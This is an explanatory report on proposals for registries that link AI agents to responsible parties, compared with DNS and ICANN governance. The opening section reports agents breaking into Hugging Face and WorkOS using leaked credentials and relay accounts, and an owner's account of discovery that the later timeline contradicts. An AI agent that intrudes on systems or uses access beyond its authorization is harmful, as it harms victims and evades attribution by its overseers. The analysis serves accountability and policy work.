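# What Internet Naming Governance Teaches About an International Registry of AI Agents

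## How internet names are governed, and what an agent registry would do

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, writing code or negotiating, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent registry is a record that links an agent's identifier to facts about it, above all its responsible party, the person or organisation that answers for it. No single registry covers the world's agents, but companies, engineers and governments have proposed several, and many of the proposals build on the domain name system (DNS) or copy its institutions. The DNS is the distributed directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has coordinated it since 1998, under US government oversight until 2016. ICANN is a private non-profit corporation in California, yet its rules bind name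 holders in almost every country. Its record is the closest thing to a long trial of the ideas that designers of agent registries now propose.

### Two intrusions of 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intruder in its production systems earlier that week. From more than 17,000 logged events, its staff reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the operation from end to end. They could not tell whose system it was or which language model drove the agents. They did not even know whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one whose weights anyone can download. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

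The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers from 11 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July the investigators connected OpenAI's own agents to the break-in. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

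So nine days passed between the break-in and the discovery of the intruder's owner. For between four days and a week, Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate, but according to the later chronology, the alert came eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

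The link came from the owner's side, not from the victim's excellent logs, partly because the agents acted through other people's accounts. They used Hugging Face users' login credentials that were exposed on the internet, and OpenAI later found that they had also entered four accounts on four other services, one of which served as a relay. The identifiers in such a trail lead to people who had nothing to do with the agents' actions.

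The second case is smaller but in some ways more telling, because the victim, WorkOS, sells login and identity software. On 30 October 2026 an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system connected to an internal sales tool. Three days later, WorkOS told its customers in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that someone had used an AI-assisted hacking framework against it, but named no owner. Between 3 and 5 November a security researcher contacted the company, accepted responsibility and handed over request details, timestamps and files that the agent had left behind. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched these against the logs, and WorkOS published the result on 6 November in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Attribution took four to six days from detection, or nine to eleven days from the agent's first access, which WorkOS puts at 25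 October.

Alan Wallace wrote in *Every Agent Needs a Name*, an article on the domain name industry news site CircleID, that "WorkOS did not find the owner." The company's own account supports this, since the researcher made contact after the first notice and the forensic match came later. Had the researcher kept quiet, WorkOS might still be looking. It was luck that both owners in these cases were willing to come forward once they knew. Intrusions by agents have continued. In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was after its Amazon cloud credentials, and related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

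If a registry had given each agent an identifier that led to its responsible party, Hugging Face and WorkOS could in principle have contacted that party on the day they noticed something wrong. It might not have gone so smoothly, for two reasons. These agents were taking part in security tests, and an owner has little reason to register an agent that should never meet an outsider. An agent that works through borrowed accounts is also unlikely to present an identifier of its own. A registry helps most where a relying party, meaning anyone who must decide whether to deal with an agent, can turn away agents that show no identifier. A shop or a bank can do that when an agent approaches it openly, but a registry is much less useful against an agent that bypasses the check.

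### One name, from the root to its holder

If a bookshop holds the name example.org, a customer's computer that needs the shop's address starts at the root zone, the single top-level list that gives the operator in charge of each ending, or top-level domain (TLD). The root zone's entry for .org leads to the servers of a registry operator, the body that keeps the list for one ending. For .org, this is a non-profit called Public Interest Registry. Its entry for example.org leads to the servers that the bookshop has chosen, which return the numerical address of the shop's website. Each list holds only the pointers to the next level down, so nobody has to keep a central copy of every name. Because there is one list at each level, no two people can hold the same name.

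The bookshop will probably never deal with Public Interest Registry. It bought its name from a registrar, a business that sells names, and so became a registrant, the holder of a name. According to slides from a March workshop at the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, registries maintain the database and registrars sell to registrants. There are about 1,000 registries, according to the same slides.

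Each of these relationships is governed by a contract. Public Interest Registry runs .org under an agreement with ICANN, and the registrar has its own agreement with ICANN. The standard *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* names ICANN, a California non-profit, as one party and leaves blanks for the registrar's name, type and jurisdiction. A company in Lagos and a company in Lyon therefore sign the same text, and both agreements are deemed to have been made in Los Angeles. The registrar also has separate contracts with the registry operator and the bookshop. In a draft of a related agreement, ICANN defined a registrar as whoever has signed the accreditation agreement, contracts with name holders and a registry operator, and passes registration data from the name holders to the operator.

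The rule on contact details shows how this works. ICANN wants every registrant to give true details, but it has no contract with the bookshop and no power to legislate for it. Instead, its accreditation agreement obliges the registrar to write the duty into its own contract with the customer. *ICANN obligations on Registered Name Holders*, published by the registrar Com Laude, reproduces the resulting clause. The holder must supply a full name, postal address, e-mail address and telephone number, plus a named contact person if the holder is an organisation, and must correct any of these within seven days of a change. If the bookshop deliberately gives a false address, it breaks its contract and the registrar can suspend the name. ICANN can in turn end the accreditation of a registrar that never enforces the clause, because that registrar has broken its contract with ICANN. The registrar Nameshield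 explains that names can be registered only through an accredited registrar, so a registrar that loses its accreditation loses its business.

Registry operators pass down their own rules in the same way. Vox Populi, which runs the ending .sucks, requires registrars to bind their customers to its rules on how names may be used, "as they may be updated from time to time", in a clause reproduced by the contract library Law Insider. ICANN's accreditation agreement likewise includes policies that ICANN's community later adopts by consensus, so a registrant can become subject to a rule that did not exist when it bought the name. A policy change at one corporation therefore reaches name holders through contracts that most of them have never read, whereas a treaty would need the consent of each state and then a national law to apply it to a registrant such as a bookshop.

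The arrangement has two limits. First, it covers only generic endings such as .com and .org. Country-code endings such as .de and .uk follow policies set in their own countries, and ICANN has much less control over their operators. Second, its contracts bind only the people who sign them. A customer cheated by the bookshop has signed none of them and generally cannot enforce them, even if the shop has clearly broken its terms. This is a serious gap for agents, because the people with the strongest interest in knowing who is responsible for an agent are outsiders like this customer.

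Three institutions depend on this chain, and all three reappear in the discussion of agents. WHOIS is the public look-up of who registered a domain name, and the term also covers the registration data itself. Since 2018, privacy law has led registrars to hide much of that data. The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) requires registrants of names with generic endings to go to arbitration when a trademark owner claims that they registered and used a name in bad faith. The Independent Review Process (IRP) is arbitration against ICANN itself, for claims that it broke its own articles or bylaws.

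### Four jobs for an agent registry

How much of this machinery an agent registry needs depends on which jobs people want it to do. There are at least four, and proposals do not always distinguish them. Naming gives each agent a unique identifier. Discovery lets someone find the agent and learn how to connect to it. Attribution ties the identifier to a responsible party. Permission to operate makes registration a condition of acting, either at all or in some field such as payments.

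The DNS does the first two extremely well. It also does some attribution, through the contact details that registrars collect. It hardly handles permission, since nobody has to pass an examination before putting up a website, though a registrar or registry operator can take a name out of service afterwards.

Engineers have been quick to reuse the parts that work. A presentation at a June workshop of the ITU (2026) listed several recent designs that store facts about agents in DNS records. It summed up one approach as "DNS gets you to the host", with everything else left to the application. The designs differ considerably in scope. The presentation lists DNSid as an "ownership anchor", a record signed by the entity behind the agent, and CircleID calls DNSid's design narrow. Agent Name Service (ANS), a proposed standard that ties an agent's identity to a domain name its owner controls, covers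 identity, verification and discovery.

AID, an open specification from a group called the Agent Community, provides naming and discovery without attribution. It uses one DNS record to find an agent from an ordinary domain name, and the group advertises that it "needs approval from nobody". An agent at example.net might order forty laptops on credit from a small wholesaler. The wholesaler's software looks up the name, finds the record and connects to the agent, which confirms the order. The identifier is unique and the directory has led to the right machine, but the wholesaler ships the laptops and is never paid.

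The record that led the wholesaler to the agent doesn't show who should pay. The wholesaler can next check the registration data for example.net, but that may not identify the responsible party either. The registrant may have given a false name, or the details may be true but hidden from the public. Even true, public details may not help if the registrant is a hosting company that runs agents for thousands of customers under one domain. This last problem predates agents. ICANN's accreditation agreement has a separate term, "Account Holder", for a person who pays for a name or controls its management without being its registered holder. Agents can involve even more parties, since one firm may have built the model, a second may run the service and a third person may have typed the instruction to buy laptops. Somebody has to decide which of them is responsible before a registry can record the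 answer, and that is a question of law and policy that a directory protocol can't settle.

Stronger cryptography closes less of this gap than one might expect. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), describes a second version of ANS in which a registration authority checks that the applicant owns the domain. It uses ACME, an automated protocol in which the applicant proves control by, for example, placing a given code in the domain's records. This check stops an impostor who does not control example.net from passing as the agent at that domain, but the swindler in the laptop case does control example.net and would pass the check.

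TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names* reports that the domain company GoDaddy nonetheless offers a badge to every agent in its ANS registry, so that users can tell, in the company's words, "vetted agents from potentially malicious ones". A test of domain ownership does not justify treating the badge as a sign of good conduct or a promise that somebody will pay.

The badge also shows how a registry can come to act as a licensing authority. If banks began to refuse agents without the badge, GoDaddy would in effect be deciding which agents may handle money, although no legislature gave it that task and the company may not have wanted it. Delisting, the removal or suspension of an agent's entry, would then do more harm. An agent removed from a discovery service is harder to find, but anyone who already has its address can still deal with it. When an entry works as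 a licence, delisting closes the business that depends on the agent, perhaps within minutes and in every country at once. A registry that only does naming can probably manage with light rules and a help desk, but one that gives or withholds permission needs safeguards closer to those people expect of a licensing authority or a court.

### Three questions

The rest of the inquiry turns on who governs the registry, how it resolves disputes, and how much it discloses to whom.

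Who should govern agent names is already a practical question. In 2026 ICANN took applications for new top-level domains for the first time in over a decade, and received 1,615 from 481 applicants (Coleman, 2026, *How internet domain addresses are controlled*). Ten companies, including Meta and OpenAI, applied for .agent. Each top-level domain can have only one operator, so one of these applicants may come to keep the list of names that many agents use and set the terms for holding them. OpenAI was also the responsible party in the Hugging Face case. It is fair to ask whether a company that runs agents on a large scale should also run the register in which its rivals' agents appear, and whether a government or an ICANN-like body would do better. The Agent Community, which announced its own plan to apply for .agent, writes that "goodwill is not a governance mechanism" and argues that builders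 and users should propose the policies, within ICANN's requirements.

An agent registry would face at least two kinds of dispute, which ICANN handles through separate procedures. Some would be between two outside parties over an entry, as when a bank finds an agent trading under a name like its own. These resemble the disputes that the UDRP handles. Others would be complaints against the registry itself, for example that it delisted an agent on weak evidence or recorded the wrong company as the responsible party. The registry should not judge complaints against itself, and the IRP addresses the same problem at ICANN.

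The WorkOS case shows why it is hard to decide how much a registry should disclose. WorkOS knows who the researcher is, and so presumably does the forensics firm that checked the evidence. The customers whose contact details the agent copied have read only about "a security researcher", and some may feel entitled to a name. But the researcher came forward voluntarily, and might not have done so if it had meant being named in a public registry.

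## The case for building on the domain name system

WorkOS learned who owned its intruder only because the owner wrote in. Several companies that run or sell domain names say there is already a better way to identify an agent's owner. An organisation that controls a domain can publish a record under it for each of its agents, and anyone who encounters an agent can look up its record, much as a browser looks up a website's address. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Jared Sine (2026) argues that the internet already has the blueprint. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which contributed to ANS.

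The argument is a good one, regardless of who profits from it. Naveed Ihsanullah (2026) sets out most of it in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*. Virtually every connected computer, in any country, can already resolve a domain name. Name holders have already signed registration agreements and accepted dispute procedures. Encrypted web connections and checks on email senders already rely on the DNS to tie a machine to an organisation. A new identity system would need its own names and root of trust, and would have to be standardised and deployed before it helped anyone.

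The DNS is also federated, meaning each organisation manages its own part. A bank that controls its domain vouches only for its own agents, and it can create names for five thousand of them under that domain and retire them a week later without asking a government or a competitor.

Email offers a precedent in a standard called DKIM, under which a company publishes a key in the DNS and signs its outgoing mail, and the receiving server checks the signature against the key. DKIM needed no treaty or central list of senders, and Ihsanullah models DNSid on it. But a spammer who owns a domain can also sign mail correctly. With DKIM, a receiver knows which domain to blame but still has to decide whether to trust it. The case for the DNS likewise depends on whether control of a domain is a good enough stand-in for responsibility.

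Supporters of the DNS disagree about how much of it to keep. Most would put agents' identifiers in the DNS itself and accept its governance. Others think domain names make poor identifiers because they expire and change owners. For agents, they would still copy the way ICANN's system separates making rules from keeping records and selling names.

### Agent Name Service, step by step

The fullest public account of ANS is an April 2026 Internet-Draft by Scott Courtney of GoDaddy and four colleagues. The colleagues list their affiliations as Cisco, DistributedApps.ai and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. An Internet-Draft is a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and this one expired in October, so the project's newer documents may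 differ in detail.

Suppose a travel agency owns the domain voyages.example and runs an agent that books hotels. The agency names the agent ans://v1.4.0.booking.voyages.example, which consists of a fixed prefix, a version number and an ordinary domain name. When the agency changes the agent's code, it must choose a new version number and register again, but the domain name stays the same. Courtney and colleagues want versions in the name because a company could pass a security audit and then quietly swap the model behind its agent.

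The agency applies to a registration authority, giving the name and at least one address where the agent responds, and requesting a certificate. The authority runs the automated test of domain control and repeats it at every renewal and for every new version. If the domain has passed to someone else, the authority must revoke the old registration.

The agent then receives two certificates. A certificate is a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key, so that whoever holds the matching private key can prove a right to the name. The server certificate covers booking.voyages.example, comes from a public certificate authority like the ones websites use, and stays valid when the agent's version changes. The identity certificate covers the full name, including the version. Industry rules forbid public authorities to put that type of name in a server certificate, so a private authority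 issues the identity certificate on the registration authority's behalf. Software checking an identity certificate must therefore trust that private authority as a new root of trust, which building on the DNS was supposed to make unnecessary.

Next, the registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove them without detection. The log's software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. It then hashes these hashes together in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root, which the operator signs. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes. The checker combines them with the entry's own hash and accepts the proof if the result equals the signed root. For a billion entries, the proof takes about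 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte. To drop the entry later and still produce a log consistent with the old root, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody has publicly done.

The mathematics doesn't help if the registration authority and the log's operator conspire to enter a false registration, and the draft allows one company to be both. Courtney and colleagues' main remedy is to publish the root on an independent ledger, so that nobody can backdate an entry. Finally, the agency adds a few records to its own part of the DNS. A visitor can use them to look up how to connect to the agent, where to find its log entry and what fingerprint its server certificate should have.

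### What the checks prove about a hotel booking

A family asks its software assistant to arrange a week by the sea. The assistant finds the agency's agent, which requires a deposit of €2,000. The draft lets the assistant choose from three levels of checking, depending on what is at stake.

At the Bronze level, the assistant checks the server certificate, as a browser does before it shows a padlock. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with the fingerprint in the DNS, which would expose a certificate that a public authority had issued to the wrong person. This comparison works only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects DNS answers from tampering. At Gold, the assistant also fetches the log entry, works through the hashes, and confirms that the registration is still active. The levels describe what the assistant checked rather than grade the agent, so another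 customer's assistant might stop at Bronze with the same agent.

All the checks pass, and the family pays. *ANS* (Bladel, 2026), a set of GoDaddy slides for a meeting of ICANN's contracted registries and registrars, describes how such a story could end. The family reaches the airport and there are no tickets, the hotel has no reservation, and the money and the agent are gone. According to the slides, the infrastructure to prevent this does not exist yet.

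ANS would not have prevented the laptop fraud either, because the swindler owned the domain and would have passed its checks. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the registration authority establishes who an agent is, but does not judge whether it is well run or behaves well. They leave audits and records of past conduct to other services, which could publish scores. Their draft includes a procedure for suppressing an entry when the live records no longer match the log, but none for removing an agent that matches its records and cheats its customers.

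ANS gives limited assurance even about who is behind an agent. The draft opens with a payment agent that must decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier, when an attacker may have set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. But the attacker can register that domain with ANS too. The payment agent would be safe if it already knew the supplier's real domain, or if it required a Legal Entity Identifier, which identifies a company in an international register but is optional in the draft. A Gold check also doesn't show which software is running, because the log records only the version that the owner declared.

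The log entry would still help the police investigate the family's case. It remains after the agent is gone, and it shows that somebody who controlled voyages.example registered a booking agent there on a given day. The police would know which domain to ask about, and the swindler could not erase the entry by taking the website down.

### DNSid, a record that the owner signs

DNSid has no registration authority. The agent's owner publishes a single signed line of text in the DNS, at the agent's domain name prefixed with "_dnsid". The line gives the domain of the party accountable for the agent, a reference to a log of the agent's history, and web addresses for that party's keys, the agent's keys, and a page that shows whether the owner has revoked the agent. A relying party fetches the owner's key and checks the signature.

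The first entry in the log must be signed with both the owner's key and the agent's key. A swindler therefore can't pass off an agent as a respectable company's without that company's key, and a company can't claim somebody else's agent without the agent's key. The log is most useful for establishing what was true in the past. Ihsanullah gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and is then shut down. Months later, an auditor wants to know who was responsible for the agent when it signed. The DNS shows only the current record for a name, which may have a new owner by then, but the log keeps the earlier record.

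The June presentation at the ITU classed ANS as a design that keeps most of its information outside the DNS, and DNSid as one that keeps it inside. For a relying party, it matters more that DNSid has a firmer rule about responsibility. The chain has to end at the registrant of a domain, who must be a real organisation or person and never another agent. If a platform runs agents for its customers, the platform answers for them and uses its internal records to identify which customer gave the order. The wholesaler who shipped forty laptops to an agent at a hosting company's domain would at least know whom to approach, though the hosting company might not accept that role and a court might not impose it.

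DNSid shares ANS's main weakness. Ihsanullah leaves judging an owner's trustworthiness outside its scope, so the bogus travel agency could sign its own record and pass. Tracing the owner still depends on registration data, which may be false and is private by design, so finding the person behind a name may take a request to the registrar or a legal process. Ihsanullah also lets any party run the log, and his sample record points to one under the agent's own domain. A swindler could presumably shut down such a log along with the rest of the operation.

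Ihsanullah wrote the draft at Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains (*Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, in Domain Brief, a German newsletter on the domain trade). Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, joined the project in July, according to Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026). In September, Identity Digital turned the work into a separate company called Known, according to CircleID.

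One of the draft's recommendations reflects the commercial interest. An owner may place its agents under a domain it already has, but Ihsanullah writes that governance and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own registered domain. The recommendation has a sound technical reason, because agents under a shared domain also share its reputation and legal position, but it would also sell a great many domain names. Bladel's slides compare the more than one billion agents expected by 2030 with the roughly 350 million domain names registered today. If one agent in ten had its own domain, the number of registered domains would rise by more than a quarter.

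Other domain companies have entered the field. Verisign has proposed two new DNS record types for finding agents, and by September the IETF had held a special session on the subject, called DAWN, but had not formed a working group. Elliot Noss, who used to run the registrar Tucows, has a project called Groundmark that addresses the weak point of ANS and DNSid more directly. In Groundmark, an identity service confirms who operates an agent and must disclose how it checked. A bank could then accept an agent whose operator had shown a company registration and refuse one whose operator had only answered an email.

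### The Linux Foundation takes on ANS

GoDaddy's competitors had an obvious reason to avoid ANS as long as GoDaddy controlled it. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced in June that it intended to take on ANS, and made it one of its projects on 10 November. A technical steering committee now develops the seven-document specification. Eleven organisations support ANS, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. The Linux Foundation also reports some early use, including by another of its projects, which runs an agent directory that can verify ANS identities.

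The foundation's announcement made the standard sound more finished than it was by calling the specification "now formalized". All seven documents still had version numbers of 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, and the project's website described them as drafts in active development, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a digest of a report by the French outlet ActuIA. On 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had still not adopted the change three days later. In June, reviewers at the Cloud Security Alliance had found that the sample implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration, CircleID reported. This is normal for a young standard, but a bank should not rely on this one yet.

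The move also leaves more governance questions open than the word "neutral" in the foundation's announcement suggests. A steering committee decides what the documents require, but somebody else has to run the registration authorities, set their fees and hear complaints from people whose agents the authorities refuse. Courtney and colleagues left name allocation, fees, dispute arbitration and control of the root certificates to a future white paper.

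Federation is the chief attraction of the DNS, but in ANS it is still only planned. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* quotes the foundation's June promise of a federated framework "without relying on proprietary registries or centralized control". The April draft allows anyone to operate a registration authority, but it also describes the authority as one of two "chokepoints" in the system and assumes a first phase with only one authority. Its list of future work includes a market of competing authorities under a body like the one in which browser makers and certificate authorities agree on their rules.

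### One ending with stricter rules

Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair from 1998 to 2000, accepts that the DNS by itself won't make anyone behave. She wrote about agents in her newsletter before applications for new domain endings closed in August 2026, after people had asked her whether ICANN could be a model for governing AI. She thinks ICANN is useful as infrastructure but "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator, because it leaves each registry to handle questions about who registrants are and what they do. Anyone who pays can have a .org name, although the ending's marketing suggests a non-profit. The .ai ending belongs to Anguilla, a small Caribbean territory, which earns a large income from companies with no connection to the island. The ICANN committee that was supposed to speak for ordinary users struggled to interest them, since domain names were never central to their lives.

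Yet ICANN's permissiveness leaves room for a strict registry. Applicants for .edu must be educational institutions, and those for .gov must be government offices. Dyson argues that a well-run registry for .agent could demand much more, and compares it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires audits and disclosure from companies that sell shares to the public. She writes that an AI can't be frightened with prison, so the way to make it accountable is to link it to people who can be. She does not want AI companies to set the rules, because their profits depend on the agents.

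Her candidate is the Agent Community Foundation, whose founder, Balázs Nemethi, submitted its application for .agent on 12 August. It is one of several applicants, and it chose a track that can give it priority over higher bidders if it meets ICANN's criteria for a genuine community. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) outlines the proposed registration policy. Each .agent name must have an identifiable person who has accepted responsibility for the agents that operate under it, and anyone who deals with such an agent must be able to verify this. The person's identity can stay private until there is a real need to reveal it.

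The bogus travel agency would find this harder to get past than any of the checks in ANS. If the registry checked properly, the agency would have to prove who was behind it before it had a name to show the family. Dyson expects a "Know Your Agent" regime, like the identity checks that banks make on new customers. Nemethi also notes that part of the application is proposed contract text. If ICANN accepted it, the registry's contract with ICANN would bind it to those rules, and it could impose them on registrars and name holders, as Vox Populi does with its rules for .sucks.

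The swindler could still use another domain ending. Strict rules for .agent protect the family only if its assistant, or the payment company, is more suspicious of agents that use other endings. Dyson expects .agent to serve agents sold to individuals and small businesses, while large firms rely on their own contracts and security. The Agent Community says its verification would not be limited to .agent, which would help travellers but give people less reason to buy a .agent name.

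Dyson would go further and require anyone who registers an agent to carry liability insurance. She presents this as her own view, not the foundation's policy. The idea has considerable merit because an insurer loses money if it misjudges an agent, so it has a motive to examine the agent's behavior, which domain checks don't cover. Dyson would trust an insurer's judgment over a marketing firm's, and she regards the extra cost as "good friction".

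Insurance would work better for accidents than for fraud. If an honest agency's agent booked the wrong week, a policy could pay for the family's lost holiday, but liability policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured. Insurance could protect people from a swindler only if insurers refused to cover the swindler, which would give insurers the power to decide who may have a .agent name. A student with a harmless experimental agent might find no insurer willing to quote, and would have nobody obvious to complain to.

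Dyson discloses that she is a named adviser to the foundation and has no financial interest in it. Nemethi has a larger stake. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026), the draft behind the community's discovery standard, lists his affiliation as Open Agent Registry, Inc., which would be in charge of .agent if the bid succeeded. Dyson also wants to keep the industry out of rule-making, yet the foundation's supporters include Hugging Face as well as Alibaba Cloud, Oracle and Replit, which sell AI services. They have endorsed the bid and do not control it, but a registry that depends on such companies for support may find it hard to be strict with them.

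### ICANN's structure without domain names

Christopher Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, rejects domain names as identifiers but keeps the institutions that manage them. Registrants in effect lease their names. If the travel agency stops paying for voyages.example, a stranger can register it and receive the trust the name had earned. ANS and DNSid both try to detect a change of owner, through repeated tests and through the log. Drake prefers an identifier that never changes hands. His identifiers begin with "urn:aid:global:id-" and end in twenty random consonants, in four groups of five. There are 19²⁰ combinations, about 3.76 × 10²⁵, before the registry discards any with a memorable pattern. Drake leaves out vowels because identifiers that spelled words would attract speculators. Registrars could sell readable nicknames separately.

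He divides the work much as ICANN's system does. A governance authority sets policy, accredits the other bodies and oversees disputes. A registry operator keeps the master database. Competing registrars enrol agents, check the evidence for their identities and issue the credentials that agents show to relying parties. An agent can move from one registrar to another without losing its identifier.

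Drake departs from the DNS in allowing only one registry operator for the whole system. This rule is meant to help stop a swindler from creating identities by the thousand. At the two strongest levels of assurance, every identity needs its own physical object, either a security chip in a computer or a token such as a smart card, with proof from its manufacturer. The operator records which object belongs to which identity and refuses to accept it for another. With two registries, someone could use the same chip to obtain an identity from each. If the operator were failing, the governance authority could replace it, using a copy of the database held in escrow. Agents without such hardware can still register, at a level that the registry labels as weaker.

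The travel swindler would therefore need another chip or token for each new start at the stronger levels, and its victims' complaints would stay permanently attached to the old identifier. Drake gives nobody, not even the governance authority, the power to erase or revoke an identity. If the authority expels a registrar, that registrar's agents keep their identifiers and look for a new registrar. Permanent delisting is therefore impossible, and each bank or shop decides for itself whom to refuse. This rule would make an honest company much safer from having its agent removed by mistake.

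But the family still wouldn't know whom to sue. Drake designed the system for agents first, and an agent can have a human operator but doesn't need one. He forbids the registry to include an operator's contact details in an agent's record, though registrars and other services may hold them separately. The central record can show that today's agent is the one that cheated somebody last spring, but not who owns it. Of the four jobs of a registry, Drake's system provides a very durable form of naming and leaves attribution optional.

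Drake also has a stake. He gives his affiliation as 1id.com, which his draft lists among the existing implementations. Until somebody sets up the governance authority, an interim operator would run the only registry. It would have to publish its software, keep the data in escrow, admit registrars on objective criteria and promise to hand over the role in good time. A company with a working system would be well placed to become that operator, and during the interim there would be no higher authority to decide when it should hand over.

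## The case for registries run by governments

None of the plans built on the domain name system or modelled on ICANN could make the bogus travel agency join a registry. People who want governments to run agent registries point to this weakness. Agents buy things, move money and break into computers. People harmed by them need compensation or an order that stops the agent, and those come from courts and regulators. A court can do little until it knows whom to summon, and the owners who expect a summons have the least reason to register. Registration therefore has to be compulsory, and only a state can penalize owners who don't register.

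Number plates work this way. Driving a car without one is an offence in itself, so the police can stop the car before it harms anyone. A law could also help people who have signed no agreement, such as the bookshop's cheated customer, by giving them a claim against whoever ran the shop's agent.

Officials in both the United States and China have made parts of this argument. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application* (2026), a regulator said that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions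 and loss of control. Neither country yet requires agents in general to register.

### China's registration platform

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents, usually called the Implementation Opinions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. In a clause on planning an "intelligent internet", the three bodies call on officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms". These platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents and list what each agent can do. They would also support queries about an agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates.

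China is therefore exploring a platform, and the clause doesn't require anyone to register on one. It contains no deadline or penalty and doesn't name a body to run the platform.

Accounts differ on how much force the rest of the document has. The commentary by Geopolitechs predicts that sensitive sectors "will face filing requirements", whereas *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, calls the whole document "implementation guidelines". The text supports a reading between the two. It instructs the cyberspace authorities and other regulators to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing laws and standards. The actual duties of a hospital or a bank would therefore come from those laws and from any rules the regulators write. For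 office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment, reporting and platforms' own rules. Broader legislation was still pending, and the State Council's work plan for 2026 called for faster progress on it, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

The list of things to look up also omits the agent's operator. It includes the developer, but the family that lost €2,000 on a hotel booking needs to find the travel agency, which may have rented its agent from an honest software firm. Information about deployment might lead to the agency. The clause also does not specify whether the family could make the query itself or would need an official to do it.

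### A code for each agent

China has gone further with a technical standard. On 26 June the Standardization Administration announced a seven-part series on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. Under the industry ministry's guidance, a state institute had organised more than 70 companies to write it. The parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction between agents, and the use of outside tools.

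The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes a standard for registering agents. An identity registration service provider first verifies the agent, then opens an account for it, allocates it a unique code, and issues credentials, the digital proofs that the agent shows to others. Before two agents work together, each must authenticate the other, and what they may do depends partly on the result. The standard also provides for suspending, reactivating and revoking an identity.

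Drake wanted an identity that nobody could revoke, but the Chinese standard allows suspension. A suspended agent could be shut out of every shop and bank that requires authentication, whether its owner is a fraudster or an honest company suspended by mistake. The ministry's explanation does not give the grounds for suspension or mention any way to appeal.

The codes are voluntary for now because a standard marked GB/Z is only a guiding document. The Standardization Administration plans to make the identity code standard mandatory after pilot organisations have tested it, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The administration has not announced a date. A separate notice from the administration (国家标准委, 2026) orders the drafting of a mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agent applications.

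In July, officials issued the first 2,000 or so codes in Beijing to agents in key industries, according to a state television report in 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). That is enough to test the paperwork, but it provides little evidence about whether verification would keep out a swindler, since the participating companies presumably had no wish to hide.

### An American register for consumers' agents

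Concern about competition led Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, to propose registering agents. He feared that the big online platforms would shut out independent agents or steer users towards their own. His AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, would require those platforms to give access to agents whose companies register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition.

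Senator Mark Warner's office promises a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" in its press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026). Under the office's draft bill, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), providers would register, with no separate entry for each agent. A provider is anyone who offers or operates a "custodial user agent", which is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. People who run their own shopping assistant at home are also providers, and would have to register with a federal agency before using it on such a platform.

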